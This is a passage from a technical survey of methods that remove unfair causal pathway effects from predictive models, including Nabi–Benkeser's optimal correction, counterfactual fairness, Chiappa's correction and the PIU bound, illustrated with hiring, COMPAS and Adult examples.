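| Method | Direct effect in the fitted world | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.19 | 0.999 |
| 2018 method | 0.05 | 3.497 |
| Rewritten likelihood | 0.00 | 3.377 |
| Hybrid (reweighted background) | 0.02 | 1.166 |
| Hybrid and rewritten | 0.00 | 1.569 |

Rewriting the likelihood makes the problem easier to solve but hardly improves accuracy, since it still averages over the mediator. The hybrid seems to remove the unfair effect with almost no loss of accuracy. A third simulation, with two mediators and an unfair effect of 2.39, gave similar results. The error was 2.48 with the 2018 method, 1.91 with the rewritten likelihood and 1.13 with the hybrid.

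The hybrid's result looks too good, and the published equations for the second simulation make it possible to check. The direct effect of A on a prediction, in the actual population, is a weighted average of the predictions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality therefore limits how far the effect can move for a given loss of accuracy:

$$(\text{change in direct effect})^2 \;\le\; \kappa \times (\text{rise in squared error}),$$

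where κ is the mean square of the weights. With the equations that generated these data, κ comes to about 5.2. Bringing the effect from 2.19 down to 0.05 must then raise the squared error by at least 2.14² / 5.2 ≈ 0.9, so every predictor that respects the bound in the actual population has an error of about 1.9 or more.

The hybrid's error of 1.17 is far below that. But among real applicants, its predictions must still have a direct effect of at least 1.2, and those of the combined method at least 0.4. The effects of 0.02 and 0.00 in the table hold in the fitted fair world, where the background variables have different weights than they do among real applicants. The hybrid gains its accuracy by dropping the averaging that Nabi and Shpitser introduced to deal with this difference.

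The 2018 method has the opposite problem. Its error of 3.5 is well above the minimum of 1.9, which a suitable predictor can reach using each applicant's own attributes.

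## The most accurate predictor under a bound on the average effect

Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*, leave the population as it is and change only the predictor. They search all functions of the inputs, rather than one type of model, for the function with the lowest expected error among those that meet the constraint. This predictor requires neither a fair world nor averaging. Nabi and Benkeser then applied this approach to path-specific effects and found a formula for the best predictor.

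### The Lagrangian and its two gradients

The problem is to minimise the expected squared error of a predictor f while keeping PSE(f), its unfair effect, at zero. The usual tool is a Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the error with a multiplier λ:

$$E[(Y - f(Z))^2] + \lambda\,\mathrm{PSE}(f).$$

The multiplier λ sets the weight on the unfair effect, and each value of λ has its own best predictor. At λ = 0 this is the unconstrained predictor f₀. As λ moves away from zero, the best predictors form a path that starts at f₀, and the solution is the predictor on this path whose unfair effect is zero.

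To find the best predictor for a given λ, consider raising the prediction slightly for people with inputs z. The gradient of the risk gives the resulting change in error, which is 2(f(z) − f₀(z)) relative to how common such people are. It is zero at f₀ and grows with the distance from it, so the first small correction costs almost nothing and later ones cost more. The gradient of the constraint, D(z), gives the resulting change in the unfair effect. A path-specific effect on the prediction is a weighted average of predictions,

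$$\mathrm{PSE}(f) = E[D(Z)\,f(Z)],$$

so D(z) is just the weight on people with inputs z, and it is the same for every f.

At the best predictor, the two gradients must be in the same proportion for everyone. Otherwise one could correct some people a little more and others a little less, leaving the effect unchanged and lowering the error. In symbols,

$$2\,(f(z) - f_0(z)) + \lambda D(z) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(z) = f_0(z) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} D(z).$$

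Write θ for the unfair effect of f₀ and κ for the mean squared gradient, E[D(Z)²]. Multiplying the last equation by D(z) and averaging gives PSE(f) = θ − λκ/2, which is zero when λ = 2θ/κ. The fair predictor is therefore

$$f^*(z) = f_0(z) - \theta\,\frac{D(z)}{\kappa}.$$

The mean squared correction is θ²/κ, and the expected squared error rises by the same amount because the errors of f₀ are uncorrelated with every function of the inputs. This increase matches the lower limit that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gave for the earlier simulation, so no predictor that meets the bound can have a lower expected squared error.

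When the bound is ε instead of zero, the firm keeps f₀ if |θ| ≤ ε. Otherwise, it corrects only the excess, and the loss in accuracy is (|θ| − ε)²/κ. Allowing half of the effect to remain therefore reduces the loss to a quarter of what it would be with a bound of zero.

The firm estimates f₀ with any learning method, estimates D from its nuisance models, and subtracts. Although the formula solves a constrained training problem, computing it closely resembles post-processing. The firm also has to know each applicant's sex when it makes a prediction, since D depends on sex.

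### Who gets a large weight

The gradient is simplest for the total effect of A when background variables x confound it. It is 1/P(A=1 | x) for men and −1/P(A=0 | x) for women. If only one in ten people with some background is a man, each of those men gets a weight of 10, because he represents everyone with that background in the hypothetical world where all are men.

For the natural direct effect, the gradient has a second factor:

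$$D(a,m,x) = \frac{2a-1}{P(a \mid x)} \times \frac{p(m \mid A{=}0,\,x)}{p(m \mid a,\,x)} .$$

The second factor is 1 for women. For men, it is large when a mediator value is common among women and rare among men, because the natural direct effect compares the sexes at the mediator values that women would have.

Nabi and Benkeser illustrate this with an example that has equal numbers of men and women and a mediator M that is either 0 or 1. The probability that M = 1 is expit(2x + 1.5a), where expit(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. At x = 2, only 0.4% of men have M = 0, and those men get a correction 4.4 times as large as the women's. Men with M = 1 get a correction of almost the same size as the women's, in the opposite direction.

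More generally, the gradient contains one such ratio for each mediator that stays at its baseline value in the definition of the effect. The hiring firm that objects to A → Y and A → L → Y needs the ratio for experience but not for the test.

The formula changes if the direct pathway is acceptable and only A → L → Y is unfair. The definition of the effect then treats everyone as a woman in the outcome equation, so it involves only the predictions for women, and D is zero for every man. The most accurate fair predictor therefore corrects women's predictions and leaves men's unchanged. If the firm had coded women as 1 and men as 0, the predictor would have corrected men's predictions instead.

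### A worked example

Nabi and Benkeser's main example has one background variable, X, which is uniform between −2 and 2. The probability that A = 1 is expit(x), so group 1 is common at high x and rare at low x. The unconstrained predictor is

$$f_0(a,x) = 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.75a,$$

and the total effect of A, 0.75, counts as unfair. The gradient is 1 + e⁻ˣ for group 1 and −(1 + eˣ) for group 0. Its mean square is

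$$\kappa = E\big[(1+e^{X})(1+e^{-X})\big] = 2 + \sinh 2 \approx 5.63,$$

so removing the effect raises the squared error by 0.75²/5.63 ≈ 0.10.

Nabi and Benkeser compare this with the simple remedy of predicting for everyone as though A were 0. That also removes the effect, but it lowers every prediction for group 1, half the population, by 0.75, which raises the mean squared error by 0.75²/2 ≈ 0.28.

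A fairer comparison is with the best predictor that ignores A, obtained by refitting without it, which is 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.75 expit(x). A has no effect on this predictor either, because A does not influence X here. Leaving A out increases the mean squared error by 0.75² times the average of expit(x)(1 − expit(x)), or about 0.107. The optimal correction reduces this increase by only 0.007, so most of its apparent gain over the simple remedy arises because the simple remedy is a poor one.

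This small saving comes with a large change in how the predictor treats individuals.

| x | Share in group 1 | Group 0, before → after | Group 1, before → after | Effect of A after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.85 → −0.27 | −0.52 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 → 0.77 | 1.25 → 0.98 | +0.22 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.90 → 2.02 | 1.65 → 1.50 | −0.52 |

Before the correction, the effect of A was 0.75 for everyone. Afterwards the effect averages zero but is nonzero at almost every x. Belonging to group 1 still raises the prediction for the 60% of people with x between about −1.2 and 1.2, but now lowers it for the other 40%. With the predictor that ignores A, the effect of A is zero at every x.

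The largest changes go to people who are unusual for their group. At x = −2, someone in group 1 loses 1.12 points, more than the whole effect the firm set out to remove. Members of group 1 at x = 2, who are far more numerous, lose only 0.15. Nabi and Benkeser point out that the corrections average to zero over the population, so the mean prediction stays the same. But group 1 loses 0.27 points on average, and group 0 gains the same amount.

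The formula also implies, counterintuitively, that the constraint reduces accuracy less when the groups differ more. If X ranges only from −1 to 1, so that both groups are reasonably common everywhere, κ falls to about 4.4 and the loss of accuracy rises to 0.13. If X ranges from −3 to 3, κ is about 8.7 and the loss is only 0.065. Causal researchers normally regard poor overlap between groups as a problem, which they call a violation of positivity. Nabi and Benkeser call this case a "blessing of positivity violations" because a predictor can meet the constraint by changing most people's predictions very little and a few people's drastically. They warn that most of the correction falls on those few, and suggest that users check who they are and consider constraints that hold within subgroups.

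The balance between positive and negative effects also depends on who applies. Nabi and colleagues note that a fair predictor can become unfair when the distribution of the background variables shifts. For example, the predictor from the table has an average effect of +0.17 in a new population with X uniform between −1 and 1.

### The same correction in the hiring example

In the hiring example, the firm objects to the paths A → Y and A → L → Y, which together have an effect of −2. Under the earlier assumptions about the applicants, and with normally distributed omitted factors, the unconstrained predictor A + 1.5M + L has a squared error of 1.

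If the firm restricts itself to linear predictors, the best one with no unfair effect is 3A + M + L, again apart from the constant. Its squared error is 1.5. If it allows any shape, the gradient depends only on sex and experience, and

$$\kappa = 2 + 2e^4 \approx 111, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{(-2)^2}{111} \approx 0.04.$$

The flexible predictor meets the same constraint at less than a tenth of the cost. It takes 0.04 points off every woman's prediction and adds the following to men's:

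| A man's experience | Points added |
|---|---|
| That of the average man | 0.005 |
| That of the average woman (two years less) | 0.27 |
| Two years less again | 14.5 |

Only about one man in 30,000 has the level of experience in the last row or less, yet these men account for about half of the correction to the average effect. For almost everyone else, the prediction barely changes. Among applicants with the average woman's experience, the unfair effect is still −1.7.

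A real firm would not get this predictor from its data, because the data would include almost no such men from whom to estimate the ratio. The firm would probably cap the largest weights, and the constraint would then no longer hold exactly. Still, the example shows that a small loss of accuracy can be a bad sign, because a sufficiently flexible model can change the average effect by altering its predictions for very rare kinds of people.

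### Outcomes that either happen or do not

For outcomes such as repaying a loan, the prediction is a probability, and subtracting a correction can push it below 0 or above 1. The worked example's −0.27 would make no sense as a probability. The usual loss for such outcomes is the cross-entropy, which penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The gradient of this risk is (f − f₀)/(f(1 − f)), and the condition for the best predictor becomes

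$$f(z) = f_0(z) - \lambda\, D(z)\, f(z)\,(1 - f(z)).$$

The extra factor f(1 − f) is largest at 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%, so the correction shrinks as a prediction approaches certainty. With λD = 0.2, a prediction of 50% falls to 45%, but a prediction of 95% falls only to about 94%.

Since f appears on both sides, one has to solve a quadratic equation. Writing k for λD(z), the solution between 0 and 1 is

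$$f = \frac{1 + k - \sqrt{(1+k)^2 - 4k f_0}}{2k}.$$

Nabi and Benkeser print the formula with a plus sign before the root for the baseline group, which gives values outside that range. Nabi and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the equivalent formula for the direct effect correctly.

There is no formula for λ in this case. The user tries many values, estimates the effect for the predictor that each one produces, and keeps the value that brings the estimate closest to zero. When even the predictor for a given λ has no formula, Nabi and colleagues start from f₀ and follow the path in small steps, using the two gradients to compute each step.

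Nabi and Benkeser tried the cross-entropy version on the COMPAS data, predicting reoffending from the same variables as Nabi and Shpitser. The direct effect of race was 4.4 percentage points before correction. Over 100 random splits into training and test data, their predictors ranked defendants by risk better than constrained maximum likelihood did, with either simple regressions or BART as the auxiliary models. The maximum likelihood predictor had an average direct effect of 0.13 percentage points in the test data, while theirs had exactly zero. The true effect may still differ from zero, because they choose λ to make an estimate of the effect zero, and the estimate can be wrong. They examine the size of this error in simulations with misspecified nuisance models.

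### Adding the effect to the loss

Nothing in the formula rules out a neural network for f₀. The harder part is the gradient, since the ratio for the mediators is difficult to estimate when there are dozens of them. The most accurate predictor may also be something that nobody wants to use, as in the hiring example. A common alternative is to choose a type of model and add a penalty on the estimated unfair effect to the loss that its training minimises. Because the effect is a weighted average of predictions, one such loss is

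$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (Y_i - f(Z_i))^2 + \mu \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat D(Z_i)\, f(Z_i)\Big)^2 ,$$

where D̂ is the estimated gradient and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks, can minimise this directly.

In *Counterfactual fairness*, Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020) designed a penalty for models that do not take the sensitive attribute A as an input. The penalty targets the controlled direct effect of A, with all other inputs held fixed. It is meant to stop the model from using those inputs as proxies for A, as the hiring firm's regression did.

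They first estimate each person's probability of belonging to group 1 from the other inputs, and call it b. Next they regress the recorded outcomes on A and b, which gives an estimate of the direct effect, and construct a "fair" target by taking half of this effect from one group and giving half to the other. During training, they repeatedly run the same kind of regression on the model's current predictions. The penalty grows if A still explains the predictions among people with the same b, or if the predictions depend on b more strongly than the fair target does. The total loss is

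$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}.$$

This method works for any model trained by differentiating a loss, because the regression coefficients are smooth functions of the predictions. Di Stefano and colleagues tested it on logistic regression and on XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees, but not on neural networks.

The penalty worked as intended on synthetic data with a known causal structure. Two of the sixteen inputs were pure proxies, correlated with A but with no effect on the outcome. As λ rose, their coefficients shrank towards zero, and the real mediators' coefficients moved towards their true values. A simpler penalty on the gap between the groups' average predictions pushed the coefficients far from their true values, because it also removed the indirect effects.

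The loss of accuracy on real data depended on the model. The table compares λ = 0 with λ = 0.975, where the penalty counts 39 times as much as the prediction error.

| Data and model | Performance | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Adult census, XGBoost | accuracy 85% → 83% | 0.10 → 0.06 |
| Adult census, logistic regression | accuracy 82% → 81% | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Credit risk, XGBoost | precision 96% → 89% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
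| Credit risk, logistic regression | precision 86% → 85% | 0.05 → 0.04 |

The credit data came from Experian, the credit-reporting company where all three researchers worked, and the sensitive attribute was whether a customer was over 50. Precision is the share of approved customers who do not default. The gap is the difference in the rate of favourable predictions between the two age groups. It should not fall to zero, because it includes indirect effects that the penalty does not target. Di Stefano and colleagues suspect that logistic regression changed so little because it is too simple to pick up the direct effect through the other inputs.

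### Setting the multiplier

Di Stefano and colleagues give no rule for choosing λ. They trained models at 40 values from 0 to 0.975 and plotted the results, so that a user can pick a point on the curve. For strong penalties, they found it better to start training with a small λ and raise it slowly.

A fixed penalty does not guarantee any particular bound. For the squared penalty above, when f can take any shape, the effect that remains is

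$$\mathrm{PSE}(f) = \frac{\theta}{1 + \mu\kappa}.$$

In the worked example, where θ = 0.75 and κ = 5.63, this leaves an effect of 0.11 at μ = 1 and 0.013 at μ = 10. No finite μ brings it to zero. Meeting a bound of 0.05 requires a μ of at least 2.5, but the firm can calculate this in advance only if it knows θ and κ and the model is flexible enough. Otherwise it has to train the model, measure the effect and try again. A penalty proportional to the effect itself, as in the Lagrangian, can bring the effect to zero, but only at exactly the right λ. A smaller λ leaves some of the effect, and a larger one reverses its sign.

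Programs can also adjust the multiplier during training, raising it while the estimated effect exceeds the bound and lowering it when the effect is well within it. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) explains that for neural networks the problem is usually non-convex, so training can settle on a solution that is not the best one, and that there is no straightforward way to move a network to the nearest one that meets a fairness constraint. The model can therefore drift in and out of the permitted range, and whether it ends up inside can depend on when training stops.

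*AL-CoLe* (2025) reports an experiment that measures fairness by the share of predictions that stay the same when only the sensitive attribute changes. With the standard method, the multiplier oscillated and the model's fairness oscillated with it. An augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the usual term, made both steadier. Its final model was slightly more accurate on test data than the standard method's and met the constraint better. Choosing at random among models saved at different stages of the standard method worked about as well, but requires storing and running many models. The experiment is evidence about the stability of training and does not involve effects through mediators.

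### Recent work and software

Researchers still train models this way. *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data* (2025) applies a penalty to networks of connected people, where one person's attributes can influence another's outcome. The method estimates how the predictions would differ if the sensitive attribute were set to one value rather than the other, and adds this difference to the loss with a weight λ that the user must choose. The penalty covers the attribute's overall causal effect and does not bound each pathway separately.

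Software for measuring these effects is easier to use than software for limiting them. *CausalFairnessInAction* (Mahajan, 2025) presents an open-source Python package from Amazon that divides the gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts, the last of which comes from confounding. For a logistic regression on the Adult data, the package attributes 16.5 points of the 20.3-point gap between men and women to the direct effect of sex. It can estimate these effects for 50,000 records in about half a second. But it only audits trained models, so a user who wants to enforce a bound has to build the training procedure separately.

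For attributes such as age, Edström and colleagues constrain derivatives instead of differences. A two-valued attribute has only one difference to constrain, but age has one for every pair of ages, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of ages. For example, to block the pathway from age through prior offences to a risk score, they can make the score insensitive to prior offences, or generate an artificial version of prior offences that does not respond to age and predict from that. They prove that if the product of the derivatives is zero along every pathway from the attribute to the prediction, the direct and indirect effects are zero for any two values of the attribute. Their condition must hold at every value of the attribute and of the omitted factors, so positive effects for some people cannot offset negative effects for others.

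## The view that each person must be treated fairly, not only the average

Edström and colleagues' condition rules out effects that cancel between people, which a bound on the average effect allows. Suppose two models make hiring decisions about the same four applicants. The table shows each decision twice, first with sex set to female along all pathways, then to male along only the unfair ones.

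| Applicant | Model 1, female | Model 1, male | Model 2, female | Model 2, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | hire | hire | hire | reject |
| Second | hire | hire | hire | reject |
| Third | reject | reject | reject | hire |
| Fourth | reject | reject | reject | hire |

Both models hire two of the four applicants whether all four are treated as men or as women, so both have an average unfair effect of zero. But sex makes no difference to any applicant under Model 1, while it decides the outcome for all four under Model 2.

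Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) make this objection in *Counterfactual Fairness* and argue that society should not be satisfied with a guarantee about averages. They also argue that anyone who says real effects rarely cancel so neatly is making a claim about what would happen to individuals, which the average criterion was supposed to avoid. Effects are also more likely to cancel when training aims for a small average effect. For instance, the most accurate predictor under an average bound left an effect at almost every value of the background variable.

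### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues propose a criterion for each person. Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction that someone would get if A were a and their omitted factors U stayed as they are. A predictor is counterfactually fair if switching A would not change the distribution of anyone's prediction. For a person with recorded attributes x and actual value a, this means

$$\Pr\big[\hat Y(a') = y \,\big|\, x, a\big] \;=\; \Pr\big[\hat Y(a) = y \,\big|\, x, a\big]$$

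whatever the prediction y and the alternative value a′. Checking the criterion takes three steps: infer U from what is known about the person, switch A, and recompute everything downstream. The criterion covers all pathways, so it treats every influence of A on the prediction as unfair.

The easiest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to predict only from variables that the protected attribute A does not affect. Few recorded variables qualify when A is sex or race, so Kusner and colleagues describe two other options that need stronger assumptions. The first is to assume that a hidden variable, such as a student's knowledge, influences the recorded ones, then infer it and predict from it. The second is to write full structural equations and predict from each person's residuals, the parts of their attributes that the equations do not explain.

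In the hiring example, the residuals are U_M = M − 2A for experience and U_L = L + 3A − M for the test. The most accurate counterfactually fair predictor is 1.5 + 2.5U_M + U_L. For the female applicant from the first section, whose residuals are 3 and 4, it predicts 13, and it would predict the same if she were a man. The squared error rises from 1 to 3.25 because the predictor removes the whole effect of sex, including the part through experience that the firm accepts. Its predictions are also independent of sex, so they satisfy statistical parity, the requirement that path-specific fairness was meant to relax. Kusner and colleagues prove that this generally happens when a person's attributes determine the residuals exactly.

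The criterion can also require a model to use the sensitive attribute. In one example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from colour alone will overcharge members of that race. If the relationships are linear, a regression on both colour and race subtracts the part of the colour preference that comes from race, and what remains measures aggressiveness. This works only because race has no effect on accidents in the example; otherwise, the regression would pick up that effect too.

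Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. The table gives the root mean squared error.

| Inputs | Error |
|---|---|
| Everything, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Residuals | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors were only 5–6% less accurate than the one that used everything. To test whether the first two predictors were fair, Kusner and colleagues simulated students from their fitted model and changed the students' race or sex. Both predictors' outputs changed with race but hardly with sex, which had little effect on scores in that model.

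This test takes the model for granted, and data can't fully check it. Suppose women average 5 years of experience and men 7, with the same symmetric spread around each average. Two equations fit equally well:

$$M = 5 + 2A + U \qquad\text{and}\qquad M = 5 + 2A + (1-2A)\,U .$$

A woman with 8 years of experience would have had 10 as a man under the first equation and 4 under the second. Both equations predict the same distribution of experience for each sex, so even an experiment that assigned sex at random could not distinguish between them. The second looks odd, but the only reason to reject it is a judgement about how careers work. Kusner and colleagues accept that such equations are generally unfalsifiable and call them conjectures, to be revised when new data contradict them.

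Recent work has reduced the loss of accuracy. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) adjusts the outputs of a trained model for Black and white law students. The method's error was 1.054, against 1.086 for the predictor based on inferred knowledge. Another method was about as accurate, with an error of 1.052, but its measured unfairness was 0.088, compared with 0.009 for the new method. The guarantee still fails if the inferred ability is not separate from race.

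### Correcting each person's mediators

The published version of *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) applies the same idea to chosen pathways. Under its definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had their sensitive attribute been different along the unfair pathways only. Kusner and colleagues sketch a similar definition in a supplement. In their version, mediators that are not on any unfair pathway keep the person's actual values.

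Chiappa's method picks one group as a baseline and corrects the attributes of everyone else. In the hiring example, the firm objects to A → Y and A → L → Y, and women are the baseline. The unconstrained predictor, A + 1.5M + L, gives 14.5 for a man (A = 1) with 5 years of experience (M = 5) and a test score of 6 (L = 6).

1. Recover his residuals from the structural equations: U_M = 5 − 2 = 3 and U_L = 6 + 3 − 5 = 4.
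2. Remove the unfair coefficients, which are the −3 for sex in the test equation and the 1 for sex in the rating equation.
3. Recompute the mediators. His experience stays at 5, because the firm accepts that pathway, and his test score becomes 5 + 4 = 9.
4. Predict from the corrected values: 1.5 × 5 + 9 = 16.5.

In Chiappa's own example, the unfair pathways are the direct one and every one through M, while A → L → Y is acceptable. The man's experience then falls to 3. His test score also changes because it depends on experience, even though the arrow from sex to the test is acceptable. The score becomes −3 + 3 + 4 = 4, and his prediction is 8.5.

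This method is an alternative to constrained fitting. It fits an unconstrained model to the data as they are, including the unfair effects, and corrects a person's attributes when the firm needs a prediction.

In a linear model, the correction subtracts the path-specific effect from the prediction for everyone outside the baseline group. For the pathways the firm chose, that effect is −2, so every man gains 2 points and the predictor becomes 3A + 1.5M + L. Because the unfair effect was the same for everyone, removing the average effect also removes it for each person. Removing the average does not guarantee this when the effect varies between people, or when a flexible predictor can make it vary.

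The hiring example shows what the stronger guarantee costs. If the omitted factors are normally distributed, the most accurate predictor with no unfair effect for anyone is

$$\hat Y = 3A + 1.5M + L - 2\,P(A{=}1 \mid M).$$

The last term spreads the unfair effect equally over men and women with the same experience. This predictor has a squared error of about 1.45. The flexible predictor, whose unfair effect is zero only on average, had an error of 1.04. Protecting every individual therefore reduces accuracy about twelve times as much, though the loss is still moderate. Chiappa's correction is less accurate than either. It raises the average prediction by one point, and even after subtracting that point its error is 2, because the method doesn't refit the predictor after the correction.

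### Replacing residuals with latent variables

Errors in the equations carry over into the residuals. If sex affects experience in a nonlinear way that the equation leaves out, the missing part of the effect ends up in the residual. The residual then differs between men and women, and the correction puts some of the unfair influence back into the prediction.

Chiappa's answer is a latent variable H for each mediator that needs correcting, trained to have a similar distribution in both groups. The model is a variational autoencoder. One neural network infers H from a person's attributes, and others generate the mediators and the outcome from H, A and the background variables. Training maximises

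$$\mathcal F(\theta,\phi) - \beta\, L_{\mathrm{MMD}} ,$$

where F is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data, with θ and φ the parameters of the networks, and L_MMD measures how far apart the two groups' latent variables are. The user sets the weight β. To predict for a new person, the program draws 500 values of H, regenerates the mediators with A at its baseline along the unfair pathways, and averages the resulting predictions.

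Kusner and colleagues had already criticised an earlier method that used this kind of penalty. They consider the penalty unnecessary if the model of how attributes arise is right, because the latent variable then needs no adjusting, and insufficient if the model is wrong, because making H independent of A does not correct the model. The two equations for experience show why it is insufficient. U is independent of sex in both, yet they give very different answers for how much experience the woman with 8 years would have had as a man. Chiappa and Gillam, in the 2018 version of the paper, defend the penalty with a simulation in which the model omits a nonlinear term. Without the penalty, the latent variable absorbed that term and differed by group. The penalty removes this difference, which is a detectable sign of a wrong model, but other errors in the counterfactuals can remain.

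Chiappa and Gillam first tried their method on 4,526 applications to graduate school at Berkeley. The university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. They regard the pathway through department choice as fair, so they altered the data to add direct discrimination against women. Predicting from sex and department then gave 71.6% accuracy, and predicting through the department pathway alone gave 67.9%, the target for a fair predictor. Their method reached 67.1%, so passing the data through the latent variable lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points.

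Chiappa's published paper uses the Adult census data, with the same unfair pathways as Nabi and Shpitser. The uncorrected model was 82.7% accurate. As β rose from 0 to 10,000, the corrected model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 73.4%. Chiappa treats the model at β = 5,000, which was about 78% accurate, as fair because its histograms of the latent variables look similar for men and women. On German credit data, which cover 1,000 loan applicants, accuracy was 76.0% both without the correction and with it at every β. Chiappa does not report how much of the unfair effect remained for either data set, so these results are stronger evidence about accuracy than about fairness.

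### Whether constrained fitting wastes information

Chiappa's main argument against constrained fitting concerns the information lost by averaging over mediators. In the simplest linear case, where the constraint sets the unfair coefficients to zero and leaves the others at their true values, the two methods predict

$$\hat Y_{\text{corrected}} = E[Y \mid A, C, M, L] - \mathrm{PSE}, \qquad \hat Y_{\text{constrained}} = E[Y \mid A, C] - \mathrm{PSE}$$

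for someone outside the baseline group. Both subtract the same unfair effect, but the second replaces the person's own mediators with the average for people of the same sex and background. Averaging is needed even for some mediators whose models the constraint leaves alone. If experience is on an unfair pathway and affects the test score, a recorded score already contains part of the unfair influence. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid averaging by choosing coefficients that cancel, but Chiappa points out that this cancels everything the mediator could contribute, including what is fair.

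A test on the Adult data supports the argument. Without a constraint, the unfair effect was an odds ratio of 3.64. Chiappa ran Nabi and Shpitser's method with an upper limit of 3.7, which is too high to constrain anything, and still got an accuracy of only 73.8%. Lowering the limit to 1.05 reduced accuracy to 73.4%. So averaging lowered accuracy by nearly nine percentage points, and removing the unfair effect lowered it by less than half a point more.

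Nabi and colleagues reply that Chiappa has to make assumptions about latent variables to go beyond linear models, and that these are often hard to verify. Their own result on the effect requires only the causal graph. This is an advantage for the average effect, but the graph alone does not show how the effect varies from person to person. Chiappa's complaint about lost information applies to the 2018 method but not to Nabi and Benkeser's later predictor, which uses each person's own mediators. The remaining disagreement is whether a guarantee about individuals justifies assumptions that are hard to verify.

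### The probability of individual unfairness

Chikahara and colleagues try to protect individuals without such assumptions. They consider yes-or-no decisions. Let Ŷ₀ be the decision about a person when A is 0 everywhere, and Ŷ_π the decision when A is 1 along the unfair pathways only. The probability of individual unfairness, or PIU, is the share of people for whom the two differ:

$$\mathrm{PIU} = P(\hat Y_0 \ne \hat Y_\pi).$$

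In the table of four applicants, the PIU is 0 for Model 1 and 1 for Model 2. A PIU of 0 means that the unfair pathways change nobody's decision.

The PIU can't be computed from data. In Chikahara and colleagues' example, an employer hires for a physically demanding job, and one unfair pathway runs through the number of children. For a woman, Ŷ₀ uses the number of children she has, while Ŷ_π uses the number she would have had as a man. Under the usual causal assumptions, data determine the share of people hired in each case, α = P(Ŷ₀ = 1) and β = P(Ŷ_π = 1), but not whether the same people are hired in both. Models 1 and 2 both have α = β = 0.5.

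These two shares do limit the PIU, however. Chikahara and colleagues' main theorem states that, however the two decisions are related,

$$\mathrm{PIU} \le 2\,\big[\,\beta(1-\alpha) + \alpha(1-\beta)\,\big].$$

The bracket is what the PIU would be if the two decisions were independent, so the true value is at most twice that. To prove this, they start from the largest PIU that the shares allow. When α ≤ β ≤ 1 − α, this maximum is α + β. The right-hand side of the theorem exceeds it by

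$$\alpha+\beta-4\alpha\beta = (\alpha+\beta)\big(1-(\alpha+\beta)\big) + (\alpha-\beta)^2 ,$$

which cannot be negative, because α + β is at most 1. The other cases follow by symmetry.

They then train a classifier with parameters θ to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L_\theta(x_i,y_i) + \lambda\,\big[\,\hat\beta(1-\hat\alpha)+\hat\alpha(1-\hat\beta)\,\big],$$

where L is the prediction loss and λ the strength of the penalty. The estimates of α and β are weighted averages of the classifier's outputs, with weights from auxiliary models of A that they fit beforehand. They also give a version for some cases of hidden confounding.

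### How loose the bound is

The bound is informative only when nearly everyone gets the same decision. The table covers the case where the average unfair effect is zero, so α = β.

| Share hired, α = β | Possible values of the PIU | Bound in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 0 to 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 0 to 20% | 36% |
| 1% | 0 to 2% | 4% |

With a 50% hiring rate, the PIU could take any value. Chikahara and colleagues use this to argue against bounding the average, since that point always satisfies such a constraint, but it is also a problem for their own penalty. Suppose a background variable that sex does not affect divides applicants into two equal groups, and a model hires everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Sex affects no decision, so the PIU is zero, yet the penalty is as large as it can be for a model with no average effect. A large enough λ forces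 the model towards hiring everyone or no one, which guarantees fairness to individuals but makes the predictions useless.

Chikahara and colleagues' experiments show signs of this. They compared their method with an unconstrained neural network, the same network with a constraint on the average effect, Chiappa's method, and a network that leaves out every input on an unfair pathway. The table gives test accuracy.

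| Method | German credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 81.0% | 83.2% |
| Average effect constrained | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| PIU penalty | 75.0% | 75.2% |
| Chiappa's correction | 76.0% | 73.4% |
| Inputs on unfair pathways left out | 73.0% | 74.7% |

The German test set has only 100 people, so differences of a few points there mean little. On Adult, the PIU penalty brought both the average effect and the bound close to zero. But the bound can approach zero only if the classifier gives almost everyone the same prediction, and the classifier's 75.2% accuracy is no better than that of predicting a low income for everyone, which would be right for about 76% of people in the full data set. Constraining the average effect instead lowered accuracy by only two points. That network's bound on the PIU stayed large, which Chikahara and colleagues take as a reason to doubt that it is fair to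 individuals. However, the bound would also be large for a perfectly fair classifier that predicts high incomes for a sizeable share of people.

The true PIU is available only in synthetic data, where the structural equations are known, so Chikahara and colleagues simulated hiring for the physically demanding job, with 5,000 applicants for training and 1,000 for testing. With logistic regression as the classifier, accuracy was 87.8% without a constraint, 83.4% with the average constraint and 78.2% with the PIU penalty. The average constraint brought the average effect close to zero but left the PIU well above zero, which shows that effects on different people can cancel out, at least in simulated data. With a neural network, the PIU penalty reduced the PIU to about 5%, and penalising the true PIU directly reduced it to 2.6%.

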